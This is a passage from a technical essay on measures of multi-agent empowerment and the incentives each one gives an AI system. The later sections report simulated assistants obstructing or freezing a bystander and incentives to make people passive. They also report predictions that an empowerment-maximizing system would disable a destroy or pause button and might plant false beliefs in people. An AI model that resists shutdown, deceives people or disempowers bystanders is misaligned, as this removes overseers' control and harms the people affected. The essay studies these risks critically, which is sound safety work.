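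max I(A,B; R | C) = independent-action capacity.

The signal affects the world only through the members' actions, so the chain rule divides the joint information into two parts:

I(A,B; R) = I(C; R) + I(A,B; R | C).

The two people in the canoe can both steer left or right according to the same coin flip. Someone who sees which branch they take learns 1 bit, all of it about the coin. If that person already saw the coin land, the branch adds no information about either paddler.

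The best plan on the scale is less extreme. The pair can carry it out with a signal that sets both members' actions a third of the time, so that either both add the weight or both leave it off. The rest of the time, each member chooses independently. Of the 1.585 bits, 0.585 are about the signal and 1 bit is about the members' own choices, which would have conveyed 1.5 bits without a signal. The signal therefore adds 0.585 bits while the members lose 0.5, which raises the total by 0.085 bits. Other signals can produce the same plan with a different division, but the members' part never exceeds 1.5 bits.

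Whether the group deserves credit for the first part therefore depends on where the signal comes from. If a captain on the bank calls out "left" or "right", the canoe's 1 bit is the captain's influence, and the paddlers and captain have it together as a group. If the signal comes from a coin toss, the outcome shows only how the coin fell, not what anyone decided.

Members of a crew must exchange information to make decisions that reflect what they want, but joint capacity assumes that this exchange uses no resources. This is so even if a defender of joint capacity treats the random signal as a stand-in for the decisions of a crew that already has a way of making them.

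The facilitator theorem is consistent with the 2012 result, although the theorem gives an unlimited return and the 2012 result gives none. The facilitator knows the members' messages, and all 1.585 bits it helps them convey on the scale are about those messages, whereas a coin carries no information about them. Coordination increases the members' own influence only if the signal that produces it carries information about what they are trying to do.

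### Plans and conversations

Coordinating takes the least communication when the members agree on a plan beforehand, because they need not communicate while they act. For example, two paddlers can write down a list of lefts and rights for the whole trip, which is a common signal fixed in advance. The list works well if they know from the start what they will want, but it doesn't let them respond to anything they learn on the way.

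Conversation lets members coordinate on what they want now. *On the Power of Cooperation* describes a model by Willems in which two members exchange a limited number of bits before they act. Their total capacity then lies between two bounds:

independent-action capacity ≤ capacity with conversation ≤ independent-action capacity + bits exchanged.

In the canoe example, A can tell B which way to steer at each fork. This one bit of communication per fork raises the pair's capacity from 0.5 bits to 1 bit. Less communication would not be enough, because the pair reaches 1 bit only if their actions always match, and all the information that makes them match has to pass between them.

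With two members, one round of conversation achieves as much as several, but with three, extra rounds can help. Noorzad and colleagues consider A and B, who cannot talk to each other but can both talk to a third member, who has no message to convey. If everyone speaks once and at the same time, the third member has nothing useful to say. In a second round, this member can reply to what A and B said and so act as a facilitator. On suitable channels, the gain per bit from the first few bits of these replies is again unlimited. The order in which members can speak may therefore matter as much as how much they can say.

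### Learning from outcomes

Members who cannot talk may still learn about each other from the results of their actions. Suppose the two people at the scale can see every reading. A person who added a weight and sees a reading of 1 knows that the other did not. After each weighing, each person therefore knows what the other did, though an outsider who sees only the reading may not.

They can use this knowledge to help the reader. In 1,000 weighings, each person freely chooses whether to add the weight, so together they make 2,000 bits of choices. About 500 of the readings will be 1, and for each of these the reader needs 1 more bit to know who added the weight. Both people know all 500 missing bits, so they can act as one sender and convey them at log₂ 3 bits per weighing, which takes about 315 more weighings. They therefore send 2,000 bits in 1,315 weighings, or 1.52 bits per weighing, compared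 with 1.5 for people who cannot see the readings. They exchange no messages apart from the weighings.

*Perception-action loops of multiple agents* cites a 1987 theorem by Thomas that this kind of feedback can at most double the total capacity of a channel with white Gaussian noise, however many senders share it. For general channels with k senders, Thomas proved only that feedback multiplies the total capacity by at most k, and conjectured that a factor of two might be the limit there too.

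When a large group's individual pushes are weak, doubling its capacity through feedback achieves much less than a shared plan would. Suppose ten people push a cart, and each push has a hundredth of the power of the noise. Acting independently, they have a capacity of 0.069 bits. Feedback could raise this to at most 0.138 bits, but their joint capacity with a shared plan is 0.5 bits. They can hardly detect one another's pushes in the cart's movement, so they learn little from it about when to push together.

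### Correlation without messages

Separated people can produce correlated results without communicating by sharing a pair of entangled particles in advance and each choosing a measurement based on their own message. Leditzky and colleagues proved that such entanglement can increase the total information two senders convey through a non-quantum channel. Seshadri and colleagues later showed that the increase is roughly 5% on one such channel, built from a puzzle called the magic square game, where the earlier proof had established only 1%.

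Non-signalling correlations are a broader class, which includes some that physics does not permit. Fawzi and Fermé (2022) applied them to the scale in *Multiple-Access Channel Coding with Non-Signaling Correlations*. If the two people and the reader share such correlations, the people can convey any of 72 combinations of messages in four weighings without error, which is 1.5425 bits per weighing. Yao and Jafar's later theorem gives the full 1.585 bits, but with a chance of error that shrinks towards zero as the series of weighings gets longer. Fawzi and Fermé also prove that the capacity region does not change if each sender shares a correlation only with the reader, so the correlation has to link the two senders.

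Yao and Jafar also show that non-signalling correlations among k senders multiply the total by at most k, and that some channels come arbitrarily close to this limit. Joint capacity had no such limit on the device with matching dials. The limit applies here because each sender still has a separate message. One person can convey at most 1 bit through that device when the other's dial setting is known, so two people with non-signalling correlations are limited to 2 bits. A single controller of both dials has 4.09 bits with 16 settings and more with larger dials, so most of that joint capacity is available only to someone who chooses for both people.

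### Sensing the other agent

Animals and robots often coordinate by watching each other, without sending deliberate messages. In the 2007 grid experiment by Capdepuy and colleagues, agents that could collide had more empowerment when they sensed more bits of each other's position, from 0 to all 6. The grid's edges wrapped around, and each bit of a sensor reading had a 20% chance of being reset at random. The experiment measured each agent's empowerment over one step without giving the agent its starting position.

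Neither sharing positions nor colliding gave any benefit on its own. Because the grid is symmetric, an agent that may start anywhere with equal probability is equally likely to end up in any cell whichever way it moves, so its own position reveals nothing about its action. If the agents can pass through each other, the partner's position adds no information. If they collide, however, their relative position gives some information about their actions. For example, an agent pressed against the left side of its partner has probably tried to move right.

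The effect was small, with empowerment always below about 0.016 bits. Part of it was inevitable, since adding a reading to a sensor can never reduce the capacity of the channel to that sensor. The experiment shows that an agent gains nothing from watching a partner whose position its own actions cannot affect, at least when only its sensor readings count. It measured each agent's individual empowerment, so it doesn't show that the pair could do more together.

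### When the message is also an action

The facilitators and conversations described so far use communication channels separate from the world that the members are trying to influence. Many groups have no such channels. Ants, for example, leave trails on the ground they walk on, and drivers signal their intentions partly by how they drive. Capdepuy and colleagues (2012) point out that such agents must divide the environment's capacity between the signals that coordinate them and the influence they want to have.

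Suppose the two paddlers in the canoe cannot talk but can see each other's strokes. At one fork, each steers at random. At the next, both steer in the direction A just chose. The second branch therefore reveals A's first choice exactly, and the first branch reveals something about B's. Together the two branches give 1.31 bits, or 0.66 bits per fork, compared with 0.5 for paddlers who never coordinate and 1 for paddlers who can signal without using their strokes. The pair gets about a third of the benefit of coordination because they use every other fork partly to signal.

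On the device with 16 settings, the same scheme gives 2.17 bits per step, compared with about 1.5 bits without coordination and 4.09 bits with a free signal. A's first setting again serves as the message, and both people then turn their dials to it. Other schemes may do better in both cases, but none can reach the joint capacity at every step, because the members have not yet communicated at the first step.

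To account for the communication that coordination needs, an analyst can treat a series of steps as one channel, with no outside signal, in which each action may depend on what its agent has already observed. Coordination then raises the measure only after the agents have used some of their actions to arrange it. The result is close to the independent-action capacity over a short horizon, and over a longer one it depends on how well the agents can observe each other and how quickly their signals go out of date. Directed information provides the mathematics, but the calculation has to cover every rule by which each agent might respond to what it observes, and the number of such rules grows far faster than the number of action sequences.

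## What an AI system would do under each measure

Engineers who want an AI system to empower several people at once must choose a quantity for it to maximize. They could choose joint capacity, the sum of people's individual empowerments, or the fairness aggregate, and the system could act very differently under each.

### Four devices for Ann and Bob

Suppose the system can build one of four devices for two people, Ann and Bob:

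1. A console with eight settings that only Ann can use. Each setting produces a different outcome.
2. Two separate consoles with two settings each, one for Ann and one for Bob.
3. One light that Ann and Bob share, with a switch for each of them, wired like the staircase light.
4. The matching device, with an eight-setting dial for each person and a display that shows the setting only if the dials match.

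The table gives each device's score in bits. The best fixed-baseline sum adds up each person's empowerment, measured while the other person holds the most helpful action. The noise-baseline sum assumes instead that the other person acts at random and that the person being measured can't see those actions. The fairness aggregate also assumes the other person acts at random. It counts each outcome of the whole device as one goal and uses ξ = 1 and ζ = 2.

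| Device | Joint capacity | Best fixed-baseline sum | Noise-baseline sum | Fairness aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann's console | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3.02 |
| 2. Separate consoles | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3. Shared light | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4. Matching device | 3.17 | 2 | 0.75 | −1.17 |

The matching device has nine outcomes, including the dark display, so its joint capacity is log₂ 9 bits. Ann's individual capacity is 1 bit if Bob's dial stays still. If Bob turns his dial at random, it matches Ann's one time in eight. The display reveals her 3-bit choice when the dials match and nothing about it otherwise, so her capacity is 3/8 of a bit.

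Under the aggregate measure, Ann has 3 bits at the first console because she can attain all eight outcomes. Bob can attain any given outcome one time in eight, so he has log₂(8 × (1/8)²), or −3 bits. The aggregate is −log₂(1/8 + 8), or −3.02. With separate consoles, each person can attain any of the four possible outcomes half the time, so each has 0 bits and the aggregate is −1. At the shared light, each person has −1 bit. On the matching device, each person can attain any of the eight settings one time in eight and the dark display seven times in eight, so each has −0.17 bits.

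A system that maximized joint capacity would therefore build the matching device. It would build Ann's console if it maximized either sum, and the separate consoles if it maximized the aggregate. Maximizing independent-action capacity would also lead it to build Ann's console, because the matching device provides only about 1.5 bits without a shared plan. The noise-baseline sums would be the same with a hostile partner as with a random one, because on these devices no behavior by the partner hides a person's influence better than random action.

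The example favors Ann because her console has eight settings, while the separate consoles have four between them. If the system could give Ann and Bob consoles with four settings each, the pair would score 4 bits by joint capacity and by both sums, more than any of the four devices in the example. A system maximizing any of these measures would concentrate control only when doing so gave a larger total.

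Giving Bob's empowerment more weight in the sum would not solve the problem. If Bob's bits count more than twice as much as Ann's, the separate consoles score higher than Ann's console. But a system that could also build an eight-setting console for Bob would build that one instead. Whatever the weights, giving eight settings to the person with the larger weight scores at least one and a half times as much as giving each person two.

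### How the list of goals changes the choice

The aggregate's preference for separate consoles depends on what counts as a goal:

| Goals counted | Ann's console | Separate consoles | Shared light | Matching device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome of the device | −3.02 | −1 | −2 | −1.17 |
| Every outcome except the dark display | −3.02 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Only a person's own console, if the consoles are separate | −0.17 | 0 | −2 | −1.17 |
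| Every outcome and the present state | 0 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.08 |

In the last row, Ann's console ties with the separate consoles, however many settings it has. This row is the closest to Heitzig and Potham's usual definition, but it leaves out discounting, and any discount breaks the tie in favour of Ann's console. With a discount factor of 0.99, Ann's console scores −0.006 and the separate consoles −0.014. Raising ξ from 1 to 2 reverses the order, giving Ann's console 0.31 and the separate consoles 0.97. So ξ = 1, which Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, is too low to guarantee the equal division here.

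Another odd consequence of counting every outcome of the device as a goal is that giving people more settings doesn't raise the aggregate. If the system replaced the two-setting consoles with consoles of a thousand settings each, the aggregate would still be −1. Each person would gain log₂ 500 bits, or about 9, over their own console but lose the same amount over the other person's, which would be harder to predict. More settings raise the aggregate only if people's goals concern their own consoles. It then rises from 0 to 1 when each console has four settings instead of two.

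An AI system that maximizes goal attainment could therefore easily raise its score if it could influence its own list of goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note. They do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

Heitzig and Potham have the system choose at random, favouring options with a higher aggregate, rather than always maximize the aggregate, because it may miss important aspects of power. For a single choice with their other parameters set to 1, the probability of an option is proportional to 2^(βP), where P is the aggregate and β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. With β = 5 and the scores in the first table, the system would build the separate consoles 63% of the time, the matching device 35% and the shared light 2%, and would almost never build Ann's console.

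### Incentives that follow from the formulas

The incentives in this part follow from the formulas, so readers can check them without training a system. Checking them this way does not show whether a trained system would act on them.

Joint capacity does not measure who holds control. Ann and Bob have 2 bits with separate two-setting consoles, and Ann alone has 2 bits with a four-setting console, so a system maximizing joint capacity could take Bob's console away and make up the loss by giving Ann two more settings. Ann's console would need only ten settings to score higher than the matching device. If the engineers counted the system's own actions among the group's, the system could also raise the score by taking control itself.

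A system with this objective would have no reason to help people coordinate either. The matching device is nearly useless to Ann and Bob unless they can agree on a setting, but joint capacity is calculated as if they already can, so installing a telephone between them would not raise the score.

A fixed-baseline sum counts shared control once for every person who shares it. If ten people each have a switch on one XOR lamp, each has 1 bit and the sum is 10 bits, the same as if each had their own lamp. A system maximizing this sum that had to pay for lamps would therefore wire everyone to one lamp, and could add another bit by connecting another person. The ten people would then have a joint capacity of 1 bit, instead of the 10 bits they would have with separate lamps.

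A noise-baseline sum avoids this double counting but can reward a system for making people passive. If the system locks Bob's switch for the shared light, Ann has 1 bit of empowerment and the sum rises from 0 to 1. Jamming Bob's dial on the matching device raises the sum from 0.75 to 1. If the baseline comes from a model of how Bob actually behaves, the system could get the same increase for the light by persuading Bob to leave his switch alone.

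The incentive appears only where people interfere with each other enough. With separate consoles, disabling Bob's would lower the sum from 2 bits to 1. In the earlier example, two carts are joined by a cord and pushes are 15 times as powerful as the noise. Holding one person still raises the sum there when more than about 27% of a push's power crosses to the other cart.

The fairness aggregate can create the same incentive, even though it gives more weight to weaker people. Locking Bob's switch at the shared light raises Ann's score from −1 bit to 1 and leaves Bob's at −1, so the aggregate rises from −2 to −1.32. Bob loses nothing by this measure because his switch was already worth nothing while Ann kept scrambling its effect. On the matching device, jamming Bob's dial raises the aggregate from −1.17 to −0.83, which is better than the separate consoles' score. Ann can now choose between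 a lit and a dark display, and that gain outweighs Bob's small loss. An aggregate that averages over other people's behaviour protects a person's control only if that person could use it reliably before the system intervened.

### An assistant, a user and a bystander

An AI system may also serve one person and leave everyone else out of its objective, as the flock in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* did when it served one leader. Yang and colleagues tested how such a system affects a bystander in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds on a 5-by-5 grid. A user and a bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Walls and movable boxes can block their way. An assistant learns by trial and error to help the user.

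Yang and colleagues trained each assistant with one of two objectives. Some maximized the user's empowerment three steps ahead, without knowing the user's goal. Others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander.

To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each of that person's possible first moves many times, has everyone else move at random as a noise baseline, and records where the person is after three steps. It gives all first moves equal probability instead of searching for the best distribution, so the result is mutual information and may be lower than the true capacity.

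The bystander counts as disempowered if its empowerment over a whole episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
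| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For assistants that maximized empowerment, the rate was at most 56%. The last two rows, where the assistant is most capable, are the only ones in which the two objectives differ by more than chance would explain.

Some assistants obstructed the bystander directly. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In other layouts the bystander started in a corner, trapped by a box that the assistant never moved.

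The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because the comparison is with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident. The bystander would also stay trapped with no assistant, so compared with that case the trained assistant took nothing away. The percentages therefore combine harm assistants caused with help they failed to give. They also count layouts, so they do not measure how much empowerment the bystander lost.

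Freezing is the closest test of the incentive to make people passive. Assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, and that assistants that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander because empowerment was already calculated as if the bystander would move at random.

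This explanation is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the deduction about noise baselines. Making someone passive raises the score only if the calculation accounts for the change. If the calculation still treats a frozen person as moving randomly, freezing them gains nothing. A more accurate model of the bystander could therefore make the assistant more likely to freeze them.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least some fixed amount. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed everything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander is worse off overall. This conclusion nearly restates its conditions, so the evidence on how often such losses happen comes from the simulations.

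### Including the bystander

In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on what they call joint empowerment, which is the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, each totalled over the episode. This is a noise-baseline sum rather than joint capacity. They credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but that paper's collective measure is a maximum over all the agents' actions together.

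The experiment used 110 layouts in which an agent had to collect a key before entering its goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than in the main experiment. Switching to the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

This improvement left the user worse off. Across the 106 layouts, the user reached its goals significantly less often and the bystander significantly more often. In one layout that the paper examines closely, both still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the assistant owes its user, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth for choosing the weights. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

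The result shows that including a second person can prevent much of the harm, even with a simple sum. But a system could still raise the sum by giving the user more control than the bystander loses, so the result doesn't show that the sum divides control fairly. Yang and colleagues did not test joint capacity or the fairness aggregate.

### Predictions for the fairness aggregate

Heitzig and Potham predict how a system would behave if it pursued their aggregate over the long term. They prove four of these predictions in simplified situations, each with only one person.

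One concerns how many options the system would offer. Suppose each option leads to a different goal and the person sometimes chooses the wrong one, more often when the menu is longer. The best number of options is then about

(e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where b measures how reliably the person chooses. A system that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham present their result as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but the limit is generous. With ζ = 2 and b = 3, the system would offer 19 options, from which the person would choose the intended one only 53% of the time. With five options the person would succeed 83% of the time but have 1.8 bits of power instead of 2.4.

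The system would also ask people to confirm their orders. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted chance of getting the intended result is 89% without confirmation, 96.4% with one confirmation and 95.8% with two, so the system would ask once. The third proof shows that if a person is perfectly rational, the system does at least as well by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, because the person can then plan around it.

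The fourth, less reassuring prediction is that a system with a pause button and a destroy button would, under most conditions, let a person use the pause button but would disable the destroy button. Destroying the system would permanently remove the power its help provides, whereas pausing it would remove that power only temporarily. If the person is likely to pause the system often, or relies on it heavily, it would disable the pause button too. In one numerical example, where the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, the system disables the pause button once the chance of a pause at each step exceeds about one in eleven.

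Heitzig and Potham do not base their predictions about how the system would act with several people on formal analysis. They expect it to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. They also expect that it might gain power unintentionally, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand.

Their prediction that the system would usually divide resources equally follows fairly directly from the formula. If each unit of a resource gives 1 bit and there are four units, dividing them equally between two people gives an aggregate of 1, while giving them all to one person gives −0.09. They note that the preference can reverse when power rises steeply with the amount a person holds. For instance, if four units buy a machine worth 3 bits and fewer units buy nothing, dividing them gives −1 and giving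 them all to one person gives −0.17.

The most troubling conjecture is that the system might give people false beliefs about one another. People act partly on what they expect others to do, and accurate expectations sometimes lead to a result that is worse for everyone. If a false belief would lead to a better result, spreading it raises the aggregate.

The two people on rafts illustrate how this could work, although their figures are empowerments and not individual powers. Each had 2 bits if one pushed only along the river and the other only across it, but competition left them with 1.37 bits each. Suppose the system tells each person that the other can push with twice the power they actually have. Each then expects so much interference in the other's direction that pushing there seems pointless. This false belief keeps them to their own directions, so they have 2 bits each. If they learned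 the truth, they would start competing again.

Any measure that takes its baseline from people's actual behaviour can create this incentive. Joint capacity does not depend on what people believe or are likely to do, so it cannot create the incentive, but it also gives a system no motive to correct people's mistakes or to make its own behaviour predictable.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another and how they behave, but have not tested it. They also say it is unclear whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's total power. That argument assumes the total captures everything that matters about power. But a person whose choices depend on a lie has less control over their life, in a sense that is missed when power is measured in goals or bits.

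The only experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper involves one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because there is only one person, the experiment doesn't test whether the rule for combining people's power is fair.

### Language models with one user or several

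*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to a programming assistant based on a language model, training it to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer. The assistant adds the longest continuation that a language model judges sufficiently likely, then stops. Predictable text offers the programmer little real choice, so writing it automatically leaves more time for decisions that matter. The method accounts for only one person, not for a colleague who has to work with the same program.

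*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the influence of the AI agents themselves to evaluate their abilities. Engineers could compare an agent's measured influence with the power of the people around it, but the measure does not show whether that influence helps or harms them.

Language models that serve several people face a more basic difficulty in balancing their users' interests. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as maximizing a weighted sum of those interests within rules about authority and privacy. The paper reports tests of 26 models with simulated users. In one test, the model had to follow senior staff over junior staff when their instructions conflicted. In another, it had to guard confidential information such as salaries, and in a third it had to arrange meetings,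 giving everyone equal weight. Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations grew longer.

These tests measure obedience to stated rules, not empowerment. Ranking people by authority is also nearly the opposite of the fairness aggregate, which gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. But the failures are relevant to any objective that covers several people, because a model that loses track of whose instruction takes priority would probably also have trouble tracking whose control it is reducing.

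Evidence from ordinary use is still mostly about the person in the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real interactions with AI assistants on a large scale and finds that the assistants have meaningful potential to disempower their users. It leaves to future research how users may disempower other people through their assistants' actions.
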